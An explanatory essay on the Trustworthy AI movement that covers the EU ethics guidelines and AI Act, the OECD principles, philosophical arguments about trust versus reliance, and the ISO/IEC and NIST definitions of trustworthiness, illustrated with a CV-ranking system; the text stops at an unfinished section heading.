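# Trustworthy AI: trustworthiness of systems, actors and processes, and the state of the standards

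## What the Trustworthy AI movement is and what it wants

Trustworthy AI is a movement in policy, research and standard-setting. Its supporters try to make artificial intelligence safer by agreeing on requirements for AI systems and for the organisations that build, sell and use them, and by checking whether those requirements are met. The phrase became the name of a programme in 2018 and 2019, when a group of experts used it in ethics guidelines for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). In the same period the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles that used the term. Neither text is legally binding, but much of their vocabulary was carried into the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is.

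### An example and the basic terms

Suppose a software company trains a system on past hiring decisions to score job applicants' CVs. An employer buys it, runs 400 applications for one vacancy through it and interviews the 20 people with the highest scores. The applicants chose neither the software nor the company that made it, and most of them will never learn why they ranked where they did.

The AI system in this case includes the trained model, the surrounding software, the data and the screen on which a recruiter reads the ranking. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exclude software that merely executes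 rules written by people. A program that learned from past hires what a promising CV looks like therefore meets the definition, but one that sorts applicants by years of experience, using a rule set by a personnel manager, does not.

The life cycle of a system runs from planning and design through data collection, model building, testing, release, operation and monitoring to retirement. The OECD points out that these phases often repeat and need not come in a fixed order. The software company may well retrain its ranker every few months, in which case last year's test results describe an earlier version of the system.

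The company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Someone who uses AI at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements, methods or vocabulary for repeated use. For example, a standard might describe how to test a ranking system for bias. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The provider may carry it out alone unless an outside body is required to do it.

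### The 2019 Ethics Guidelines

The European Commission presented a strategy for AI in April 2018 that called for more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. For the framework, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members from research, industry and civil society. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The number of ethical principles for AI was already growing, and a company that wanted to follow some could not easily tell which to choose. The Commission asked the group for a single European framework that practitioners could use, and gave it nine months.

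The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft gave trustworthy AI only two components, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, followed by five principles and ten requirements. A six-week public consultation drew more than 500 comments. Some commenters thought the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow, because people in Europe need the same protection from systems whose providers are based elsewhere. Many more objected to the way the draft mixed ethics with law. The group had put fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical values together under "ethical purpose", and critics thought this could allow ethics-washing, the use of voluntary principles as a substitute for binding rules. A small legal task force within the group then separated law from ethics in the text.

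The group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. Each requirement is necessary, but none is sufficient. A hiring system can comply with every statute and still treat people badly in ways the law does not yet cover, and a system designed with good intentions can do harm because it does not work. The group also applied the three requirements to the people and processes around a system, partly in response to critics who held that nobody can trust a machine.

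Below the components, the group set out four ethical principles drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people should be able to find out what a system does and why. The draft had a fifth, beneficence, or doing good, which according to Smuha was among the most controversial points in the group. The group dropped it as a principle, but part of it remains in one of the requirements.

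From the principles the group derived seven requirements. The table gives the topics under each of them, with an illustration from the hiring case.

| Requirement | Topics it covers | What it might mean for the applicant-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Can a recruiter overrule the ranking, and does she have the time to? |
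| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Does the same CV get the same score twice? Can an applicant raise it with hidden text? |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Who can read the applications? Do the training records contain errors? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Do applicants know that software ranks them? Can the employer explain a low score? |
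| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility, participation of those affected | Does the system mark down women, or people with gaps in their careers? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | What happens to jobseekers if most large employers buy the same ranker? |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress | Can an outsider audit the system? Where does a rejected applicant complain? |

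The requirements can conflict. Testing whether the ranker disadvantages people with disabilities requires data about disability, but privacy is a reason not to collect it. Commenters asked what to do in such situations, and the group added a section on trade-offs. In it, the group asks practitioners to weigh the conflicting demands, but some rights, including human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not be developed or used in that form.

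The last layer is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions a developer or deployer can answer. The group had wanted to test the list on real cases before publishing it but did not have time. The Commission therefore ran a pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with an open survey and in-depth interviews, and the group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. ALTAI is a self-assessment checklist that can help a conscientious provider find weaknesses in its system, but it includes no outside check to distinguish that provider from a careless one that fills in the list and changes nothing. The experts had already warned in their 2018 draft that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes".

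### From voluntary principles to law

The OECD worked on almost the same schedule. Its group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research funding, workers' skills and international co-operation.

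The OECD principles resemble the European text because several experts sat on both groups and the Commission had a seat in the OECD's. The OECD also chose to use the same term. But the Guidelines are more detailed. Smuha describes the OECD principles as relatively abstract, whereas the Guidelines, for instance, call for outsiders to be able to audit systems above a certain level of risk.

The principles probably spread more easily because they are abstract. Forty-two countries adopted them at the start, and in June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from them. *AI Watch*, a regulation tracker from the law firm White & Case, puts the number of adhering governments at 46 by July 2021. *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), from the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists Japan, the United States and the EU among the jurisdictions that have embraced them,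 and describes the Recommendation as non-binding but a political commitment. Such wide support is evidence of little more than a shared vocabulary, because governments with very different ideas about labour law can all endorse fairness if none of them has to specify what a hiring system must do to be fair.

The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also extended the principles to cover misuse and uses the maker did not intend.

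In Europe, the expert group itself began the move to binding law. In June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, it published policy recommendations asking the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for AI that can significantly affect people's lives. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in a later introduction to the law. In recital 7, the lawmakers wrote that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account, and *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles. Providers' binding obligations are in the articles that follow the recitals.

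Those articles sort uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows as a pyramid. The top level contains nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026 under the amended Act. The high-risk level covers uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as exam scoring, credit scoring, safety components in transport, and CV-sorting software for recruitment. The applicant-ranking system is therefore high-risk, but the high-risk rules do not apply to its provider and deployer until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator.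 Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as chatbot disclosure and the labelling of generated content, according to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal-risk and has no special obligations. The level depends more on the use than on the technology, so a language model that is minimal-risk when it drafts a party invitation becomes high-risk when it ranks CVs.

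### Safety, rights and a market

The movement aims to prevent harm, protect people's rights and give people good reason to adopt AI. The aim of adoption has been there from the beginning. In their 2018 draft, the experts argued that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI", and they hoped that Europe could develop a "unique brand" of the technology. The OECD's members wrote of "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The AI Act is a trade law as well as a law about safety and rights. According to its first recital, it is meant to improve the EU's internal market and to promote the "uptake of human centric and trustworthy" AI alongside a high level of protection, and it stops member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act allows it.

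The economic aim has done the movement some good. It gives companies a motive to take part before any law compels them, and it brought ministries of industry into discussions with consumer groups. But uptake depends on what buyers believe about a system, and a reassuring label can change their beliefs without making the system or its users any less harmful. The hiring case has a further difficulty, because the software company needs the confidence of the employer, its customer, and has little commercial reason to win the confidence of the rejected applicant. Any protection of her interests will have to come through the other two aims.

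### How the approach differs from work on the models themselves

Much technical research on AI safety is called alignment. Alignment researchers try to change a model's aims or behavior, for instance by rewarding it during training for answers that people judge to be good. The Trustworthy AI movement mostly leaves that work to developers and relies instead on requirements, a clear division of roles, documents, checks, and legal liability when something goes wrong.

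If the ranker has learned to mark down people who took time off to raise children, an alignment researcher would look for the fault in the model. The training data rewarded the wrong thing, so the researcher would change the data or the objective and train again. A regulator in the Trustworthy AI tradition would start with the organisations. The regulator would ask whether the provider tested for this kind of bias and kept the results, who at the employer reads the rankings critically, and whether the applicant knows that software ranked her and can challenge the outcome.

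In recital 9 of the AI Act, the lawmakers left existing rights to compensation untouched and explained that documentation and record-keeping duties should make those rights more effective. A job applicant who suspects discrimination can already go to court, but she usually lacks evidence of how the employer reached its decision. Good records could supply it.

Legal and technical work cannot replace each other. A legal duty to make a system robust or explainable achieves little if engineers do not know how to do so or how to measure whether they have succeeded, and training a ranking model better does not prevent an employer from using it for a purpose it was never built for.

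The expert group argued about how far into the future its guidelines should extend. Smuha reports that the members were most divided over artificial general intelligence (machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can) and machines that would make and act on their own moral judgments. They debated the subject until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserve study, but they could not agree on whether such machines were among those risks. The requirements they did agree on fit a product with a known seller and buyer and a defined use, like the applicant-ranking system, more easily than they fit a general-purpose model whose developer cannot list in advance how people will use it.

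## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An employer that buys the applicant-ranking system depends on it, because wrong scores lead to interviews with the wrong people. It is less clear whether the employer trusts the system, or whether software can deserve trust at all. Philosophers had debated these concepts for more than thirty years before the expert group put "trustworthy" in the title of its guidelines.

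Trust is the attitude of someone who depends on another and expects them to act well. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Reliance means depending on something to behave as expected, without attributing goodwill or commitment to it. An office worker relies on the lift in her building but trusts the neighbour who collects her children from school.

### Trust in a bad system and reliance on a good one

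Suppose the recruiter trusts the ranking software because it has clean charts and prints a precise percentage beside each name. After a few weeks she stops reading the CVs with low scores. The provider never tested the software on applicants over fifty, and it scores them almost at random. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call such trust unwarranted, because trust is warranted only if the system's own trustworthiness produces it. A polished interface and an accurate model often go together, because a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. The paper cites a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

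Their definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how far users trust a system, make the system worse (or replace it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. If the recruiter's trust does not change, it did not come from the quality of the scores. The test could show that her trust is unwarranted even when the system is excellent, in which case she avoids harm only by luck. When Jacovi and colleagues wrote, few researchers had tried to measure unwarranted trust, although one experiment they cite suggested that even data scientists are susceptible to it.

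Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) warn in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that assuring people a human is involved could raise trust even where that human has little or no effect on the outcome. They describe a Japanese experiment on care plans for people in nursing care, in which more respondents preferred a plan prepared with AI to one prepared without it if they had read that a human remained in the decision loop.

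A hospital might use software that flags dangerous combinations of drugs. Its results have been checked for years and contain very few errors, but nobody trusts it because the management introduced it without consulting anyone and the staff suspect it is meant to replace them. The hospital is still right to rely on it, and if nurses dismiss its warnings out of resentment, patients will suffer. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness warrants, and they neglect a good one when they trust it too little.

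The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give people evidence of it that they can judge for themselves. Deceivers attract trust and honest people often fail to win it, so an institution that aims for more trust can succeed by deceiving people better. Laux and colleagues recount one of her examples, the annual reports to the UK Parliament detailing the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were meant as a sign of trustworthiness but seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. They may still have made trust better placed, since some readers may have learned things that gave them good reason to trust less.

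### Betrayal and disappointment

The usual way of separating trust from reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about, so they must leave some things with others. Baier cannot always watch her stamp collection, for example, and if the person in charge of it sells the stamps, she has a complaint against that person. Trust, in a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Disappointment is the fitting response when someone merely relied. The encyclopedia's example is an alarm clock, whose owner is not betrayed when it breaks.

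By the same reasoning, when we monitor and constrain people, we rely on them without trusting them, because we give them no chance to prove themselves. Philosophers disagree about how much vigilance is compatible with trust, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists as an open question. But if Baier's followers are roughly right, logs, audits and conformity assessments mostly let people rely on AI providers without trusting them, which is not a defect for anyone who cares more about safety than about goodwill towards the industry.

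### The argument that machines cannot be trustworthy

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, attacked the group's central term within days of the Guidelines' publication. In extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the text the best in the world on its subject but says he is not proud of it, and he dismisses the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". He argues that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that an unethical government with good, robust AI will behave unethically with more success. He also accused the group of ethics washing, but his conceptual objection does not depend on that charge.

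Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, worked the objection out in detail. Its structure is roughly this:

1. To trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill towards you, or to honour a commitment for which you can hold them responsible.
2. An AI system has no goodwill, and nobody can hold it responsible.
3. Only something that people can trust in this sense can be worthy of trust.
4. AI systems can therefore be reliable, but only people, and perhaps their institutions, can be trustworthy.

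Ryan arrives at the first premise by comparing three accounts of trust. In all three, the person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not happen. The rational account requires only this, which makes trust a kind of prediction. The affective account adds the other's goodwill, and the normative account adds a commitment that the other ought to honour. AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and plan accordingly, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy.

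The example is convincing about employers, but the premise is weaker as a general claim about trust. Baier included the words "or at least let down", but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers ignored them and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. People also trust a colleague to do careful work without having any view about her feelings towards them. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that Ryan applies standards from human relationships to machines without showing that they are appropriate.

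The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp drop the goodwill condition. On their account, which *Beyond the algorithm* summarises, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and goodwill only strengthens that disposition. An artefact's obligations come from the function its designer intended and the function it has acquired through a history of successful performance. This keeps trustworthiness distinct from mere regularity, but it has an awkward result in the hiring case. If the designer built the ranker to favour people who resemble past hires, the ranker meets that obligation by favouring them, and an obligation to be fair would have to come from another source.

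Goodwill is also a problem for Ryan's conclusion. A software company can sign contracts and pay damages, but it is doubtful that it has feelings towards its customers. If trust requires goodwill, then either companies, like machines, cannot be objects of trust, or trusting a company means trusting the people who work there. Ryan sets out both views of organisations and does not choose between them. The part of the premise about responsibility is easier to defend, because a court can hold a company responsible but not its software.

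The second premise looked stronger in 2020 than it does now. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, because general AI was still speculative. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, already fit that category poorly, since they can take on work their providers never listed. They can also produce messages about how much a user is counting on them. To the user, this looks much more like being moved by someone's trust than anything a credit-scoring program does. Ryan would answer that programmed reactions are not feelings and that nothing matters to a machine, but this is a claim about consciousness, which an agent's behaviour alone can neither prove nor refute.

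The absence of responsibility does not depend on consciousness in the same way. An agent that sends money to the wrong account has nothing of its own to repay it with. Ryan discusses an imagined case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light although the passenger's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal, since the robot could not freely have done otherwise. Others have argued that the makers of learning machines cannot fairly be blamed either, because they do not fully control what the machines do. Ryan rejects this. He argues that a carmaker whose self-driving system causes a crash cannot use the car's autonomy as an excuse, and he would apply the same rule to every organisation that develops or uses AI. This part of his case becomes more urgent as agents become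 more capable, because providers will be more tempted to blame an agent that decides more for itself.

Defenders of the term can most easily reject the third premise. In *Trustability and trustworthiness* (2026), the philosophers Romaric Jannel and Jonathan Tallant distinguish whether a system, or the institution behind it, merits trust by being reliable, fair and accountable from whether it is the kind of thing to which trust between persons can apply at all. They call the second question trustability. The first question still makes sense if the answer to the second is no. In *Keep Trusting* (2024), Zanotti and colleagues argue that trustworthiness in AI need not mirror trustworthiness in people, and could consist of reliability together with features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

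Much of this dispute is about wording. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but a system that consistently marks down women when ranking applicants is reliable in the ordinary sense, and the expert group wanted to exclude such systems. Ryan also worries that if people keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI", they may assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) raises the same practical concern, which is harder to answer. For example, telling a rejected applicant that "the AI" was untrustworthy does not identify whom they could sue.

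### Contracts and institutions

In a more technical reply, Jacovi and colleagues hold that a person always trusts an AI model to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A contract may be explicit or implicit, but they think anyone who discusses trust in a system should state it. In their definition, a person H trusts a model M to keep a contract C if H believes that M can keep C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does, so there is no trust where H sees no risk. M is trustworthy with respect to C if it can in fact keep C.

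This makes it possible to test trustworthiness one contract at a time. The recruiter might trust the ranker to give the same CV the same score twice but distrust it to treat career breaks fairly, and she could be right about both. Each of the seven requirements in the Guidelines can supply such contracts. Some trust can be warranted even in a poor model. Suppose a model that recommends "interview" or "reject" is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that it is nearly always right about engineers and nearly always wrong about nurses, the recruiter can safely use it for engineers, even though its average accuracy has not changed.

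*Trust in AI* (2022) treats trust as an estimation problem. Given a model f and a contract C, one scores how likely one thinks f is to satisfy C, based on its behaviour. If an employer's contract is that equally qualified men and women get equal scores, the evidence might be a test on several thousand matched pairs of CVs. The employer then weighs the trust score against the consequences of failure to decide how much work to leave to the model, on a ten-level scale that ends in full autonomy.

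An estimate of this kind depends on the quality of the evidence behind it. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on tests as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. The test cases must resemble the cases the system will handle later, and the measure must capture what the contract specifies. Fairness is hard to test because it has several formal measures and no system can satisfy them all. Users can also be wrong to believe that a contract will hold. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that contractual trust does not by itself imply appropriate trust, because the user's beliefs may have little to do with what the system can do.

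Ryan could also reply that this is reliance again. Jacovi and colleagues reserve "reliance" for automation to which people attribute no intentions, and avoid the word for AI because people do attribute intentions to it. But they agree that an AI system has no real intentions, so on their account a user's reliance becomes trust because she is mistaken about the machine. That distinction seems weak to me, but little depends on it, because the useful part of their proposal, the demand for a stated and testable contract, works equally well whether we call the user's attitude trust or reliance.

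A more serious gap concerns people who never chose the system. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as involving the acceptance of vulnerability, and when they discuss loan applicants, they add the condition that the applicants have a choice about using the model. Our jobseeker had no such choice. She is exposed to the ranker without trusting it or deciding to rely on it. Her protection depends on whether the system and the organisations behind it are in fact trustworthy, not on her attitude towards them.

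The institutional accounts are more promising for her. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute splits trust in AI into two parts: relying on the system to behave as expected, and trusting its developers not to exploit people's confidence in them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Ryan accepts trust of this kind. He compares it to a passenger complaining to an airline about poor service without knowing which employee was at fault. On this reading, much of the movement's programme is compatible with his argument, because the expert group asked for trustworthiness in people and processes as well as in technology. But someone has to work out which organisation is responsible for what, and in the hiring case the provider and the employer will each have reasons to say the other is responsible.

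### How guidelines use the words

Most AI guidelines do not distinguish between these meanings. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) examined about 100 documents from governments, companies and research institutions. Nearly all those that mention trust treat it as a good thing to build, earn or increase, and only a few warn against trusting too much. They disagree about who should trust (citizens, customers, doctors) and about whom or what to trust. They often make transparency a condition for trustworthiness, but they also link the word to privacy, robustness, economic growth and women's economic empowerment. Reinhardt found no single principle common to all the documents and argues that "trustworthy" has become an umbrella term for whatever people consider good.

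Because of this looseness, a developer who reads that both transparency and privacy make AI trustworthy may settle for whichever is cheaper. Many of the documents also assume that people will trust trustworthy systems and therefore use them. Reinhardt objects that people decide whether to give their trust, and that a refusal deserves respect. A human voice makes a virtual assistant easier to trust without giving any evidence that it deserves trust, and she thinks that encouraging trust in this way can even make the assistant less trustworthy.

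She also points out that people need trust mainly where they lack knowledge. Someone who fully understood how the ranker works would not have to trust it, so transparency reduces the need for trust. She suggests that societies may need "institutionalized forms of distrust" more than they need trust in AI. She compares binding standards and mandatory audits to the checks and balances of a democracy, which exist because nobody should have to take a government's good intentions for granted. This seems to me the most useful idea in the debate, because it gives the movement a reason for its checks that holds even if Ryan is right about machines.

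### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

A term that covers everything good is too broad to use in legislation. According to Laux and colleagues, the European Commission narrowed "trustworthiness" in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act by treating it as acceptability of risk. They note that the proposal required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The requirements assessed included risk management, and any residual risk had to be "acceptable". The Commission justified its proposed bans by calling the banned practices "unacceptable". Lawmakers kept the test of acceptable residual risk in Article 9 of the Act they adopted in 2024.

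Deciding what is "acceptable" requires a value judgment. Suppose the provider finds that its ranker wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, and 6% of those with a disability. Engineers can measure both rates, but they have no special expertise in judging whether the gap is tolerable or how much the provider should spend on closing it. Under the proposal, the provider would usually answer those questions itself, although it profits from the sale and the applicants bear the consequences of the errors. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic because experts decide on behalf of the public. They also note that the proposal defined roles for providers, users and authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

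They also object that a provider assesses its system before it goes on the market, whereas trustworthiness has to be kept up through continuing controls, communication and accountability. An employer may use the ranker carefully in its first year and in the second let it reject applicants without anyone reading their applications, with no change to the software. A risk category also doesn't capture where people want a machine involved. In another of the Japanese studies, respondents trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parental support than with questions about sorting waste, but neither use counted as high-risk in the proposal. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports a related criticism from healthcare, that the focus on risk leaves out the relationships that patients' trust depends on.

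For some systems, an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, checks the provider's work. Laux and colleagues warn that a lenient assessor might expect repeat business, because the provider pays the assessor and, under the proposal, could choose which one to hire. They want intermediaries that are impartial in practice as well as on paper. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) also highlights their suggestion to give laypeople seats on the boards that assess AI risks.

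Their critique is stronger on concepts than on evidence. They searched for research on trust in public-sector AI and kept 71 papers. Nine were empirical studies that met all their criteria, and none of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. The results also conflict: in one study, respondents gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts, while in another, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. These studies cannot establish whether the Act will increase Europeans' trust in AI. The research therefore did not justify the Commission's promise of greater uptake, but it does not show that the promise will fail.

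The Act also has a good defence. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes it as infrastructure, a system of governance that supplies proxies for trustworthiness to people who cannot inspect AI themselves. High-risk systems carry the CE mark of conformity, which Europeans know from toys and electrical goods, and human regulators oversee the process behind it. Similarly, few people who use a lift could calculate the strength of its cables. They depend on others who have done so and who face penalties for getting it wrong. Any such arrangement needs a threshold for acceptable risk, since no lift is perfectly safe. If the threshold is written down, authorities can enforce it and critics can challenge it. A law that required goodwill from providers would not have these advantages. The adopted Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions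 that deployers make with high-risk systems, which partly answers the complaint that those affected have no role.

I find this defence convincing as an account of what a product-safety law can do. But it does not justify the word "trustworthy", which implies to the public more than acceptable risk, and it depends on how good the checks behind the CE mark are. If only the provider has assessed a piece of ranking software, a jobseeker who sees the mark can infer that the provider judged the remaining risks to her acceptable, and that an authority could penalise the provider if it broke the rules in making that judgement.

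## Trustworthiness as a property of the system

Technical standards define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", with no mention of goodwill. An advisory group of ISO and IEC, which jointly write international standards for information technology, proposed this wording in 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), a progress report from the joint committee's working group on the subject. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report (TR 24028), applied the definition to AI. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary (TS 5723), then adopted it for information technology in general.

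### A definition built on evidence

In TR 24028, the stakeholders in a decision include anyone it affects and anyone who believes it affects them. A rejected job applicant is therefore a stakeholder in the applicant-ranking system. But the definition does not specify whose expectations count when they conflict, for example when the employer expects a shortlist by Friday and the applicant expects somebody to read her CV.

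The word "verifiable" makes the definition stricter than everyday usage. ISO/IEC explain in a note that it covers measurement and proof by objective evidence. A ranker might treat all applicants fairly without anyone ever having tested it. It would deserve trust in the ordinary sense, but under the ISO/IEC definition it is not trustworthy until someone can show that it is fair. This suits buyers and regulators, who can judge a system only by the evidence. The definition is lenient in another respect, because a system that provably meets low expectations counts as trustworthy.

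ISO/IEC also define trust itself, as the degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended, which Ryan would call reliance.

Verification uses evidence to confirm that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation uses evidence to confirm that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. Suppose a provider specifies that its software for ranking job applicants should agree with the employer's former recruiters in nine cases out of ten. If it does, verification succeeds. But if those recruiters were poor judges of applicants, validation fails, because the employer bought the software to find good applicants.

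Neither document sets a minimum level of trustworthiness, and TR 24028 expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. TS 5723 lists fifteen example characteristics, including accuracy, controllability, privacy, robustness and usability. Which ones apply depends on the sector and the product. Fairness and explainability are not on the list, although TR 24028 covers bias as a vulnerability of AI systems and explainability as one of the remedies. The working group has since drafted a fuller standard on trustworthiness concepts, ISO/IEC 31303, which was at the ballot stage in October 2026.

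### The American and European lists

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, drew up the best-known American list for its voluntary risk management framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics and takes several definitions from TS 5723. The table shows each characteristic beside the closest of the seven requirements in the European Guidelines.

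| NIST characteristic | Meaning | Closest European requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system fits its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment | Technical robustness and safety |
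| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, withstands attacks and unexpected events, and fails gracefully when it must | Technical robustness and safety; partly privacy and data governance |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes | Transparency; accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means for the purpose at hand | Transparency |
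| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting what others can observe or infer about them | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. If a system for ranking job applicants cannot pick out the qualified ones, it is not worth making private or explainable. Accountability and transparency affect all the other characteristics, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an opaque system is secure or fair. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, though its users will be better informed about it.

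The American list separates ideas that the Europeans group under transparency. In NIST's scheme, transparency can explain what happened, explainability can explain how the system reached its decision, and interpretability can explain why, in terms that mean something to the user. For a rejected job applicant, transparency might reveal that she scored 41 and came 212th, and explainability that the model gives weight to unbroken employment. Interpretability would reveal that she was denied an interview because she had spent two years caring for a parent, which is the answer she could use in a complaint.

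Safety has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A ranker that rejected every woman could count as safe because it would not directly endanger anyone's life, health or property. ISO/IEC's definition of harm is similarly narrow, covering injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Discrimination falls under fairness, which is not among the fifteen examples in TS 5723.

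Two European requirements have no counterpart among NIST's seven: human agency and oversight, and societal and environmental well-being. The European Commission lists three arrangements for oversight. In the hiring case, a human "in the loop" would approve each rejection, a human "on the loop" would watch the system run and step in when necessary, and a human "in command" would decide whether to use it at all. The Commission's summary extends well-being to future generations and other living beings. NIST treats both subjects as work for the organisation. In a table comparing its framework with Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, NIST relates them to "measure", one of its four management functions alongside govern, map and manage.

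Similar headings can also cover different requirements. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft comparison with other documents, pairs "fair" with "human-centered values and fairness" in the OECD principles and with "non-discrimination" in the proposed AI Act. A provider can test for discrimination by comparing outcomes for applicants from different groups, but it is much less clear how to test for human-centred values.

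NIST treats fairness as more than a comparison of groups. It distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias, and holds that each can arise without intent to discriminate. All three could affect the ranker. Its training data might come from an employer that rarely hired women (systemic bias) and might contain too few older applicants to score them reliably (statistical bias). The recruiter might then think a score is more certain than it is because it has two decimal places (human-cognitive bias).

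This part of the framework may change. According to a notice in the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's definition of fairness refers to equity. The revision is still in progress.

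### From a characteristic to a number

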